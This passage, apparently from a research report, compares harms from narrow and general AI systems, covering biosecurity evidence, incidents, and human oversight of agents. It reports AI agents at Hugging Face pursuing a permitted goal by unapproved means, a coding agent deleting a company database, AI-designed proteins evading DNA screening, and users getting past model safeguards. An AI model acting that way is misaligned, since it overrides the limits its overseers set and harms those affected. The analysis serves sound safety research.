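The best-known experiment with a narrow tool involved chemicals. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported that they had taken a model built for discovering medicines and set it to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules. They showed how quickly a useful tool could suggest dangerous molecules, but not that anyone could manufacture the new ones or that they would be as toxic as the model predicted. A chemical also does not multiply or spread between people as an infection does, so the amount released would limit the harm from even a successful chemical weapon.

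Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order matches something dangerous, which can stop a harmful design from becoming a physical product. A 2025 study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this safeguard. The researchers used AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, then ran them through several screening programs, which missed many of them. After the suppliers improved their software, it caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

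That study found a weakness in the software and showed that the software's owners could largely fix it before anyone was known to have exploited it. However, the team used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work and did not make the harmful proteins. A variant that gets past the software may do nothing. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory, so even legitimate scientists have to test many of them.

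According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Sixteen of the designs worked. This is stronger evidence than a list of predictions because the team made and tested the viruses, but it does not show that the same models could design a virus that causes disease in people.

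Design tools are also spreading quickly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. It found that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools had both high potential for misuse and fully open source code. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

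Nobody can recall an open design tool once laboratories have downloaded it, so a narrow system of this kind can be harder to withdraw than a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest evidence on language models comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless stand-in and left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

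Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without language models. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

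This result rules out less than it seems to. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language model group would succeed. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more successes with language models would have put that group ahead.

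Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that on a typical task, a novice with language models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as one without them. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But it is consistent with their finding that, for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, people with language models were more likely to reach the step.

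Participants with language models rated them as less helpful at the end than near the start, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the models more did not do better on the one task with enough successes to check.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. If so, better models might not help much. Another is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

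Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested these explanations on one of the tasks by rereading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language model group as choosing the right materials. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which suggested that poor practical skills were the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

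The higher figure may be an overestimate, because the 29 who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, nearly half of the people who requested materials failed at a step they could have completed on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The team has not repeated the trial with those models, so it is unknown how many more people would succeed.

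Language models give novices a much larger advantage in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of such biology tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, and did better than experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that users lowered the models' performance. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

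Together, the two studies suggest that language models already make information much easier to find and understand, but that the rest of the work remains hard. They do not show how much the same help would improve a trained biologist's results, which matters because a trained biologist starts much nearer to success than an undergraduate.

### Newer trials and company thresholds

Newer evidence from laboratories is scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that involved no laboratory work. Novices wrote plans for recreating a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, and assessors checked the plans for 14 things that a workable plan would need.

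Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but it conceded that the sample was small and contained a large outlier, so the result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Comparing two models also cannot show by itself how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, which should be more informative.

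Without waiting for such trials, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse, as Bengio and colleagues describe. OpenAI treated two products as having "High" capability in this field. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning. OpenAI and Anthropic described their decisions as precautions, since they had no definite proof that their models could help a novice build a weapon but could not rule it out.

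Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card, a report on tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

The two thresholds roughly follow Sandbrink's distinction, since wider access to a known weapon means more attackers and a novel weapon could raise the maximum possible harm. But the finding about well-resourced groups does not fit his distinction neatly, because he expected language models mainly to help people with little expertise, while Anthropic describes a general model that helps people who already have a good deal of it. Outsiders cannot easily check this judgement, because developers run most of these tests on their own models and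 withhold some details for security reasons.

### A long chain of difficult steps

Sceptics argue that lack of information is not the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that many steps must succeed in sequence, and that AI helps substantially with only the earliest. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is less than 1%. Even if AI made one step certain to work, the chance would still be less than 2%.

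The case of Aum Shinrikyo supports her view. The Japanese doomsday cult had a trained virologist and still failed to produce a biological weapon. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a live virus is much harder than people imagine. When an experiment fails, textbooks are little help in working out why.

The same arithmetic can also weaken the sceptics' case, because a modest improvement at every step can matter more than a large improvement at one. If AI raised the chance of success at only one of Olvera's seven steps by a factor of 1.4, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. If it raised the chance at all seven by that factor, the overall chance would rise to about 8%.

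The trial has shown no sign of such an effect so far. If the average gain had applied fully to each of the three core tasks, people with language models should have been nearly three times as likely to complete them all as people without. Hong and colleagues estimated that they were only 1.3 times as likely, with wide uncertainty. Olvera's calculation also unrealistically gives the attacker only one try at each step. Real attackers can try again, as the trial's participants could.

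Sandbrink replies that Aum's virologist might have succeeded at one stage with an assistant that could give tailored instructions and help find mistakes, although the cult had other problems. He expects AI to be least useful for physical skills and more useful for undocumented tricks that an expert could explain if asked. The Virology Capabilities Test, a written test with difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong, provides some evidence for this. Experts scored an average of 22% and recent language models 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Each expert answered only portions of the test, and the scores don't measure whether a novice could act on the advice.

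The sceptics have the stronger argument about what novices can do today, but their case is mostly that practical obstacles make a successful attack less likely. If the weapon does not spread from person to person, these obstacles also limit the size of the attack, because the attacker has to produce and deliver enough of the weapon. A contagious disease removes much of that limit, because after the first infections the pathogen multiplies in the victims' bodies.

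### Agents that operate specialised tools

Sandbrink's distinction depends on design tools remaining difficult to use. If a general-purpose agent can run them for anyone who asks, the most severe harm it can enable is at least as great as that of any narrow tool it can run. In the hypothetical example, this corresponds to moving to the bottom row of the table, where the two effects multiply.

Sandbrink expected this to happen in stages. Language models would first let people use design tools in ordinary English, then help them turn designs into physical products. Eventually, a language model trained further on biological data might become the best design tool, and the distinction between language models and design tools would disappear.

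Bengio and colleagues report that developers are adding chat interfaces to biological and chemical software, and that AI agents can chain several such tools together and operate laboratory equipment. They found little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use for people without training.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and found that the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. Its researchers also had a 2025 model write instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully completed a routine procedure. The scores exclude tasks that a model refused to do, so they measure ability rather than what a member of the public could obtain from a model with its safeguards on.

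Robots could matter more than better advice because they do the skilled manual work that sceptics regard as the main obstacle. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a particular protein by 40%. But this was a legitimate project in an expensive, professionally run laboratory, whose owners could see what it was making and could have refused a suspicious request.

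The evidence therefore supports part of the prediction. AI agents can operate some specialised tools and some robots, mostly under the supervision of professionals who want them to succeed. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence of an AI agent that had started a weapons project by itself, obtained biological materials or carried out unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. However, the breach of Hugging Face showed that AI agents can pursue a permitted goal by means that nobody approved.

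Even when an agent and a design tool work together, the ability to design something new comes from the tool, while the agent provides access to it. A developer could therefore reduce the worst case by restricting the tool. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its protein design system. This offers little protection when the tool is already open to everyone, or when the language model has learned to do the design work itself.

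### After the system is switched off

In most of the earlier cases, stopping the system could stop further harm. Knight's losses stopped growing once it had disconnected its program and sold its unwanted shares, and the Australian government could stop creating false debts by ending the averaging. But an outbreak needs no further help from the AI system that contributed to it, so it would continue even if the developer deleted the model on the day of the first infection.

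This changes what the five factors measure. The model's speed matters before the attack, if it shortens preparation. After that, the speed of transmission between people matters. Breadth is the number of people the disease reaches, most of whom may never have used AI. Time to detection depends on doctors and laboratories noticing unusual illness, not on engineers reading logs.

Delay also does more harm than in the simple formula, where harm grows in proportion to time. Suppose that an outbreak starts with 100 infected people and the number of cases doubles every four days. There are 3,200 cases after 20 days and 102,400 after 40 days, 32 times as many. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but early detection saves far more people than the same number of days gained later.

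The deaths a biological weapon causes are irreversible, and survivors may have lasting illness. Gomez and colleagues' layers of recovery hardly apply here, because a company could have perfect control of its model while a pandemic continued. NotPetya is a closer parallel, since it also spread beyond its makers' control, but its victims could rebuild their computers.

Stopping the system comes too late, so prevention has to work before anyone makes the weapon, for example when they buy DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes a US policy of 5 November 2026 that makes voluntary screening mandatory for federally funded researchers. They must buy from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days.

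Screening works whether a design came from a chatbot, a narrow tool or a textbook. But the policy does not bind researchers without federal money. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, calls on Congress to extend the rules to them.

If prevention fails, the outcome depends on public health. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that screening was only one of many measures and called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for any future pandemic, natural or deliberate. Bengio and colleagues list cleaner indoor air, drugs that work against many viruses and better disease surveillance. These measures would be worth having even if the fears about AI proved exaggerated, which makes them easier to justify than restrictions that also slow research.

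AI can also help with the response. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how scientists used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its aims include developing vaccines faster and preventing misuse. A quickly designed vaccine still has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and an outbreak that doubles every four days would double more than seven times in the first month.

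## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases involve ten systems. Severity is on the five-level scale, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

| System | Kind | Speed | Breadth | Time to detection | Time to stop | What people could undo | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's trading program | Narrow | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | 154 stocks | Almost immediate once trading began | About 45 minutes | None of Knight's loss | 4 |
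| PocketOS's coding agent | General | One deletion in nine seconds | One company and its customers | Under ten minutes | Already over | The data, after about two days | Probably 2 |
| Robodebt | Narrow | 20,000 letters a week | About 433,000 people | Zero: officials knew beforehand | More than four years | 94% of the money, but not deaths or distress | 4 |
| pymetrics hiring models | Narrow | 4.2 million applications in four years | 156 employers | More than seven years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
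| ChatGPT's flattering update | General | Unknown | About 500 million weekly users | Three days | Two days, or five months counting from March | The update, but not deaths or crises | 3, if it contributed to deaths |
| Nudify apps | Single-purpose, often on general models | Unknown | 181 sites with 40 million visitors a month | Unknown | Still running | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok on X | General | 4.4 million images in nine days | X's users | Days to weeks | About 11 days | Some posts, but not saved copies | 3 at most |
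| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | General | 17,600 actions in a few days | Mainly one company | Up to two days for Hugging Face, 12 for OpenAI | Two days or less | The access, but not the exposure of data | 2 or low 3 |
| Biological design tools | Mostly narrow | No known attack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None yet, possibly 5 |
| Language models used in biology | General | No known attack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None yet, possibly 5 |

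Hiring has only one row because the evidence on language models in hiring comes from experiments, not from real rejections. Of the harms that have already happened, two are rated level 4, and both came from narrow systems.

### Speed, reach and delay

Knight's narrow program was by far the fastest, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Grok published about 340 images a minute during its busiest nine days, because many people were making requests at once. Together, the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face took two or three actions a minute, about the rate at which Robodebt sent letters.

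Speed is a poor guide to severity here. Knight's program acted about 45,000 times as fast as Robodebt, but each system cost its victims around US$500 million. Robodebt did as much financial damage because nobody stopped it and it ran at full scale for 38 months, about 37,000 times as long as Knight's program. The close match is partly luck, because Robodebt did not always send letters at its top rate and many letters led to no debt.

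How many people a system reached depended more on how it was distributed than on how general it was. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people because they had no other welfare agency to turn to, and pymetrics reached 156 employers by selling to them. PocketOS's agent ran on a general model but harmed only one company and its customers. Generality did help ChatGPT and Grok attract large audiences. It also meant ChatGPT's flattery could affect its advice on homework, business plans and medical problems, whereas a fault in a hiring model affects only hiring.

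Delay accounts for more of the lasting harm than speed does, but much of the delay came after the problem was detected. At Knight, in the Australian government and at X, people who could have acted knew about the problem while the harm continued. Pymetrics and OpenAI were slow to detect the problem, though OpenAI's 12-day delay did little extra damage to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. Where the harm is permanent, as with a suicide or a copied image, a faster response can limit the number of victims but can't undo the harm.

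### Good brakes and slow drivers

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), written mainly by Katja Grace, sets out why speed might threaten humanity's existence. The argument has four premises:

1. AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response.
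3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

Grace and her co-authors compare this with a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, so even brakes that stopped the car instantly would not save someone standing 40 metres ahead.

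The trading pause during the Flash Crash of 2010 shows a way around the second premise. The exchange had decided in advance what would trigger a pause, so nobody had to react during the crash. Knight had no equivalent safeguard. An automatic stop removes most of the delay from human reaction, however fast the system is.

But somebody has to define the trigger beforehand, which is harder for an agent. A runaway trading program does too much of one thing, so a limit on quantity will catch it. PocketOS's agent sent a single command that would have been normal in other circumstances. The agents at Hugging Face switched methods when one failed, so a rule against any one method would have stopped only some of them.

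A delay on destructive actions, such as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletions, avoids part of this difficulty because it applies whatever the reason for the request. In the car comparison, the delay moves the obstacle further away. A delay doesn't help with harms that are complete as soon as they happen, such as an agent reading private data.

If California's account is right, OpenAI's September 2026 incident was more a failure to stop the training run than a failure to detect the problem. Better detection would have saved only minutes, while an automatic halt could have saved most of the two hours for which the run continued.

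AI Impacts also lists objections to its own argument. One is that AI will probably help people detect and respond to risks faster. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since language models sorted its attack logs in hours instead of days. Another objection is that the argument applies to many technologies. That matters here because the best examples of harm too fast for people to stop, Knight's program and the NotPetya malware, both came from narrow systems.

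The cases cover only one kind of speed, in which a system acts faster than the people it replaces. Grace and her co-authors also consider the possibility that new AI systems, new weapons or social changes will arrive faster than before, which a trading pause would not address.

### One flaw in many places

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the best-known version of the breadth argument. It warns that a harmful general-purpose system can quickly have a global and "sometimes irreversible" impact, because companies can share such systems rapidly and use them in many sectors. As an example of reach, it notes that ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its launch.

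The 2025 edition noted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but that more people can then look for faults and release repaired versions. Repaired versions do not stop someone from deliberately misusing the original. According to the same passage, other software can also spread quickly, so rapid global impact is not unique to general AI.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues emphasize dependence more than the speed of spread. They warn that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a single fault could cause failures in several sectors at once. They add that separately developed models may share weaknesses, and that repairs after release are difficult because they disrupt services people rely on. The idea isn't new, since the 2025 edition already had a section on single points of failure.

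*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies the argument to British finance. Each firm may have good reasons to choose a leading model, but when many firms choose the same one, the whole sector is exposed to that model's faults. The paper argues that a firm's plan to switch providers in an emergency must therefore account for how many others depend on the same provider, though no single firm can fully see this. A backup provider may have capacity for one bank but not for all of them at once.

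ChatGPT's flattering update reached every user within two days, which is good evidence for the first half of the argument. OpenAI's quick rollback suggests that hosted models are easier to repair than the 2026 edition implies. But the company rolled back only as far as the March version, so a full repair can require more than a developer is willing to do.

None of the seven cases shows a single fault in a general model causing serious failures across several sectors. The closest evidence is that different language models often make the same mistakes in tests. A faulty CrowdStrike update did disrupt many sectors at once in 2024, but the product was ordinary security software. Wide distribution is clearly dangerous. Generality could increase the danger by carrying the same fault into unrelated kinds of decisions, but this is still a prediction.

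### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that organisations adopt AI slowly when the stakes are high. So they doubt that general AI will quickly take over the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 cases where software predicted people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

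They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when it was tested, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors had already begun to treat.

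Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust a system with consequential tasks only after it has worked well on less important ones. They expect regulators to add safeguards when AI enters a dangerous area, as regulators did for trading after the Flash Crash. They also think headline figures exaggerate adoption. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

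AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that *AI as Normal Technology* looks at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months choosing a prediction tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Its example of weak controls is a 2025 update to Grok, after which the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Grok was soon back in service, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

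*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the pace of adoption, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about how different AI is from earlier inventions. It also points out that AI already has a role in consequential decisions, including in the US armed forces, so the period of testing it on minor tasks first may already be over.

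The adoption figures in the reply count any use, which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor identified. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for gaps in a treatment plan has not handed over the decision. Figures for agents are more relevant because agents take actions themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of software developers used AI agents and a smaller survey from April 2026 in which 59% did. The surveys may have reached different kinds of developer, but such a large increase in about a year suggests that adoption is not slow.

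The seven cases give each side some support. Trading pauses are the kind of safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though exchanges extended them to individual stocks only after the crash. Chatbots fit the reply better, since many people were using them for mental health support before any regulator had approved one for treatment. Robodebt is awkward for both sides. Its method was so simple that slow adoption of complex AI would not have protected its victims, and existing institutions failed to stop it for years.

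Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, which resembles the breadth argument. They accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, but they see the concentration of power behind such an agent as the bigger problem and prefer to prevent it by spreading control among many companies.

### Approval without attention

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve each action will fail as a safeguard in most settings. Checking everything removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving without looking or a less careful competitor wins the business. In the breach of Hugging Face, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the agents' 17,600 actions would have needed 147 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can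 exist long before anything visibly goes wrong.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters because reviewing code does not reveal everything an agent did. For instance, the command that deleted PocketOS's database was not part of any finished program.

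Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. This does not show that warnings make people careless, because heavy users may be more likely both to know of incidents and to skip close review. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and its researchers do not claim that the sample represents all developers.

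In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured which faults people caught in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants used the agent on six small Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

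Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skilled programmers did better, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

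A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the pattern holds, people overseeing an agent that is nearly always right will see few failures that remind them to keep checking.

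Studies of medicine and other fields find similar problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In an earlier experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

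*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's reasoning does not consistently reduce people's trust in wrong advice and sometimes increases it. The review also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

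Experiments may exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, because participants often have little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. When studies of that kind did find the bias, it was much weaker.

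*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, also found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's conclusions. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who had worked without the chatbot. However, the trial does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious error by the chatbot.

Long use of AI may also weaken people's skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of working with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a machine erodes the skills that oversight requires, leaving people least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they are most needed. Testing reviewers, for example by planting known errors, would at least show when this is happening.

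### When an approval step helps

An approval step works best when requests are rare and the reviewer can see what is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants a person to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a central weakness. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, a person who checks each one for 20 seconds needs more than five hours. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, which would be eight of the 1,000. Checking only those eight, for 200 seconds each, would take less than half an hour.

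It is difficult to decide which actions belong in the small group. An agent that misjudges a command, as PocketOS's did, may not flag it as dangerous. The host's software is better placed to flag it, because it can recognise a deletion whatever the agent believes. Attackers may also try to manipulate reviewers by tiring them with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in the *Singapore Consensus*.

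People can also control an agent before it asks for anything. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it in progress, as well as reviewing the results. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, and more than half of the answers were limits on what agents can do, a clear view of their actions or a way to reverse them. Those measures still protect a user who has stopped paying attention.

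Reviewers also need the authority to refuse and enough information to know when to use it. The Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits cases show that more careful attention helps little without these.

### How the choice of cases limits the comparison

The comparison includes these cases because courts, regulators, journalists or the companies documented them well. This selection favours harms that somebody noticed and could measure, which makes detection look faster than it is. It leaves out systems whose errors nobody found. It also misses the many occasions when a safeguard worked and left nothing to report, so the cases cannot show how often approval steps or automatic limits prevent harm.

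The systems' ages also bias the comparison. Narrow systems have been in wide use for decades and general ones for about four years. Even if both kinds were equally dangerous, the worst accident in decades of use would probably be worse than the worst in four years. Investigators have also had more time to add up the older losses. Both level 4 harms predate ChatGPT's release, and courts have not yet decided what the chatbot contributed to users' deaths.

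Few of the pairs are close matches. Nudify apps and Grok produced similar images, but Knight and PocketOS differed in size, industry and what their systems could access. A fairer test would compare a narrow system and a general one doing the same job, with the same access and safeguards, for the same length of time.

None of the seven cases is a catastrophe. The largest harms were at level 4, and the biological case concerns attacks that have not happened. The cases can therefore show that narrow systems have done at least as much damage as general ones in accidents of moderate size, but not which kind is more likely to cause a disaster larger than either has caused so far.

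## What incident records and expert estimates add

Ten systems are too few to show whether general systems tend to do worse harm than narrow ones. Researchers have also classified more than a thousand reported incidents, and one team asked 272 experts how severe they expected 24 kinds of AI risk to be. This work was not designed to compare narrow systems with general ones, so it can provide only indirect evidence.

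### Capability and harm

Hoffmann's October 2025 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) comes closest to a direct answer. She concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Capability is not the same as generality, but the most capable models are mostly general ones, so a weak correlation would count against the common claim that general systems cause more severe harm.

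CSET had already annotated more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and Hoffmann used them to work out how AI systems come to cause harm. She identified six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Nudify apps |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose | Hackers write phishing messages with ChatGPT |
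| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker interferes with a system | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failures | A system makes errors or produces biased results | A program in Arkansas miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | People fail to correct a system | Staff accept implausible results from voice recognition |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Starbucks' scheduling program gives workers unpredictable hours |

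CSET had not chosen the first incidents at random, so Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of these, more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because she had too little information about the system.

Many of her examples involve narrow systems, and some of the harms are serious. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to the UK. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have suggested a fault. Staff still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas.

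Such examples prove that a system does not have to be powerful to do serious harm, but even a long list of them would not show that powerful systems are no more dangerous. They also do not establish that capability and harm are only weakly correlated. Hoffmann did not calculate that correlation, which would have required measures of both for every system, including systems that harmed nobody. Her sample contains only reported incidents, and she did not compare their severity.

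Later in the study she writes, more cautiously, that a system's propensity to harm is "not always tied to its capabilities". The evidence supports this weaker claim, which is also enough for her practical argument that rules based on a model's computing power would miss many harmful systems. Robodebt, for example, would fall far below any computing-power threshold.

### Severity scores over time

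MIT's AI Incident Tracker scores the severity of incidents in the same database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of incidents with moderate or high scores for several types of harm has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The Initiative's *Number of People Affected* reports that high-severity incidents exposing more than a million people to risk also rose sharply in 2024.

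Both findings are counts, so they don't by themselves show that the spread of chatbots is to blame. If the number of reports doubles, the number of severe ones will roughly double too, even if the typical incident is no worse. Exposure to risk also doesn't measure harm, since a fault in a popular product can put millions of people at risk and hurt very few.

A change in the mix of scores would be better evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* describes such a change. Over seven years, fewer incidents each year have received a "negligible" rating for toxic or malicious content. This kind of harm may be getting worse, or people may have stopped reporting trivial cases, such as a chatbot's rude answer, because they are no longer news.

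None of the tracker's published findings compares narrow systems with general ones. Users can filter its charts by a system's purpose, but that is a poor guide to how general the system is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that image, video and voice generators now account for about half of reported incidents, a group that could include both a nudify app and a chatbot such as Grok. TIME points out that the underlying database groups chatbots with self-driving cars. Mylius told the magazine that this makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns". Researchers would have to go back to the original reports to separate narrow systems from general ones, and those reports often do not identify the model behind a product.

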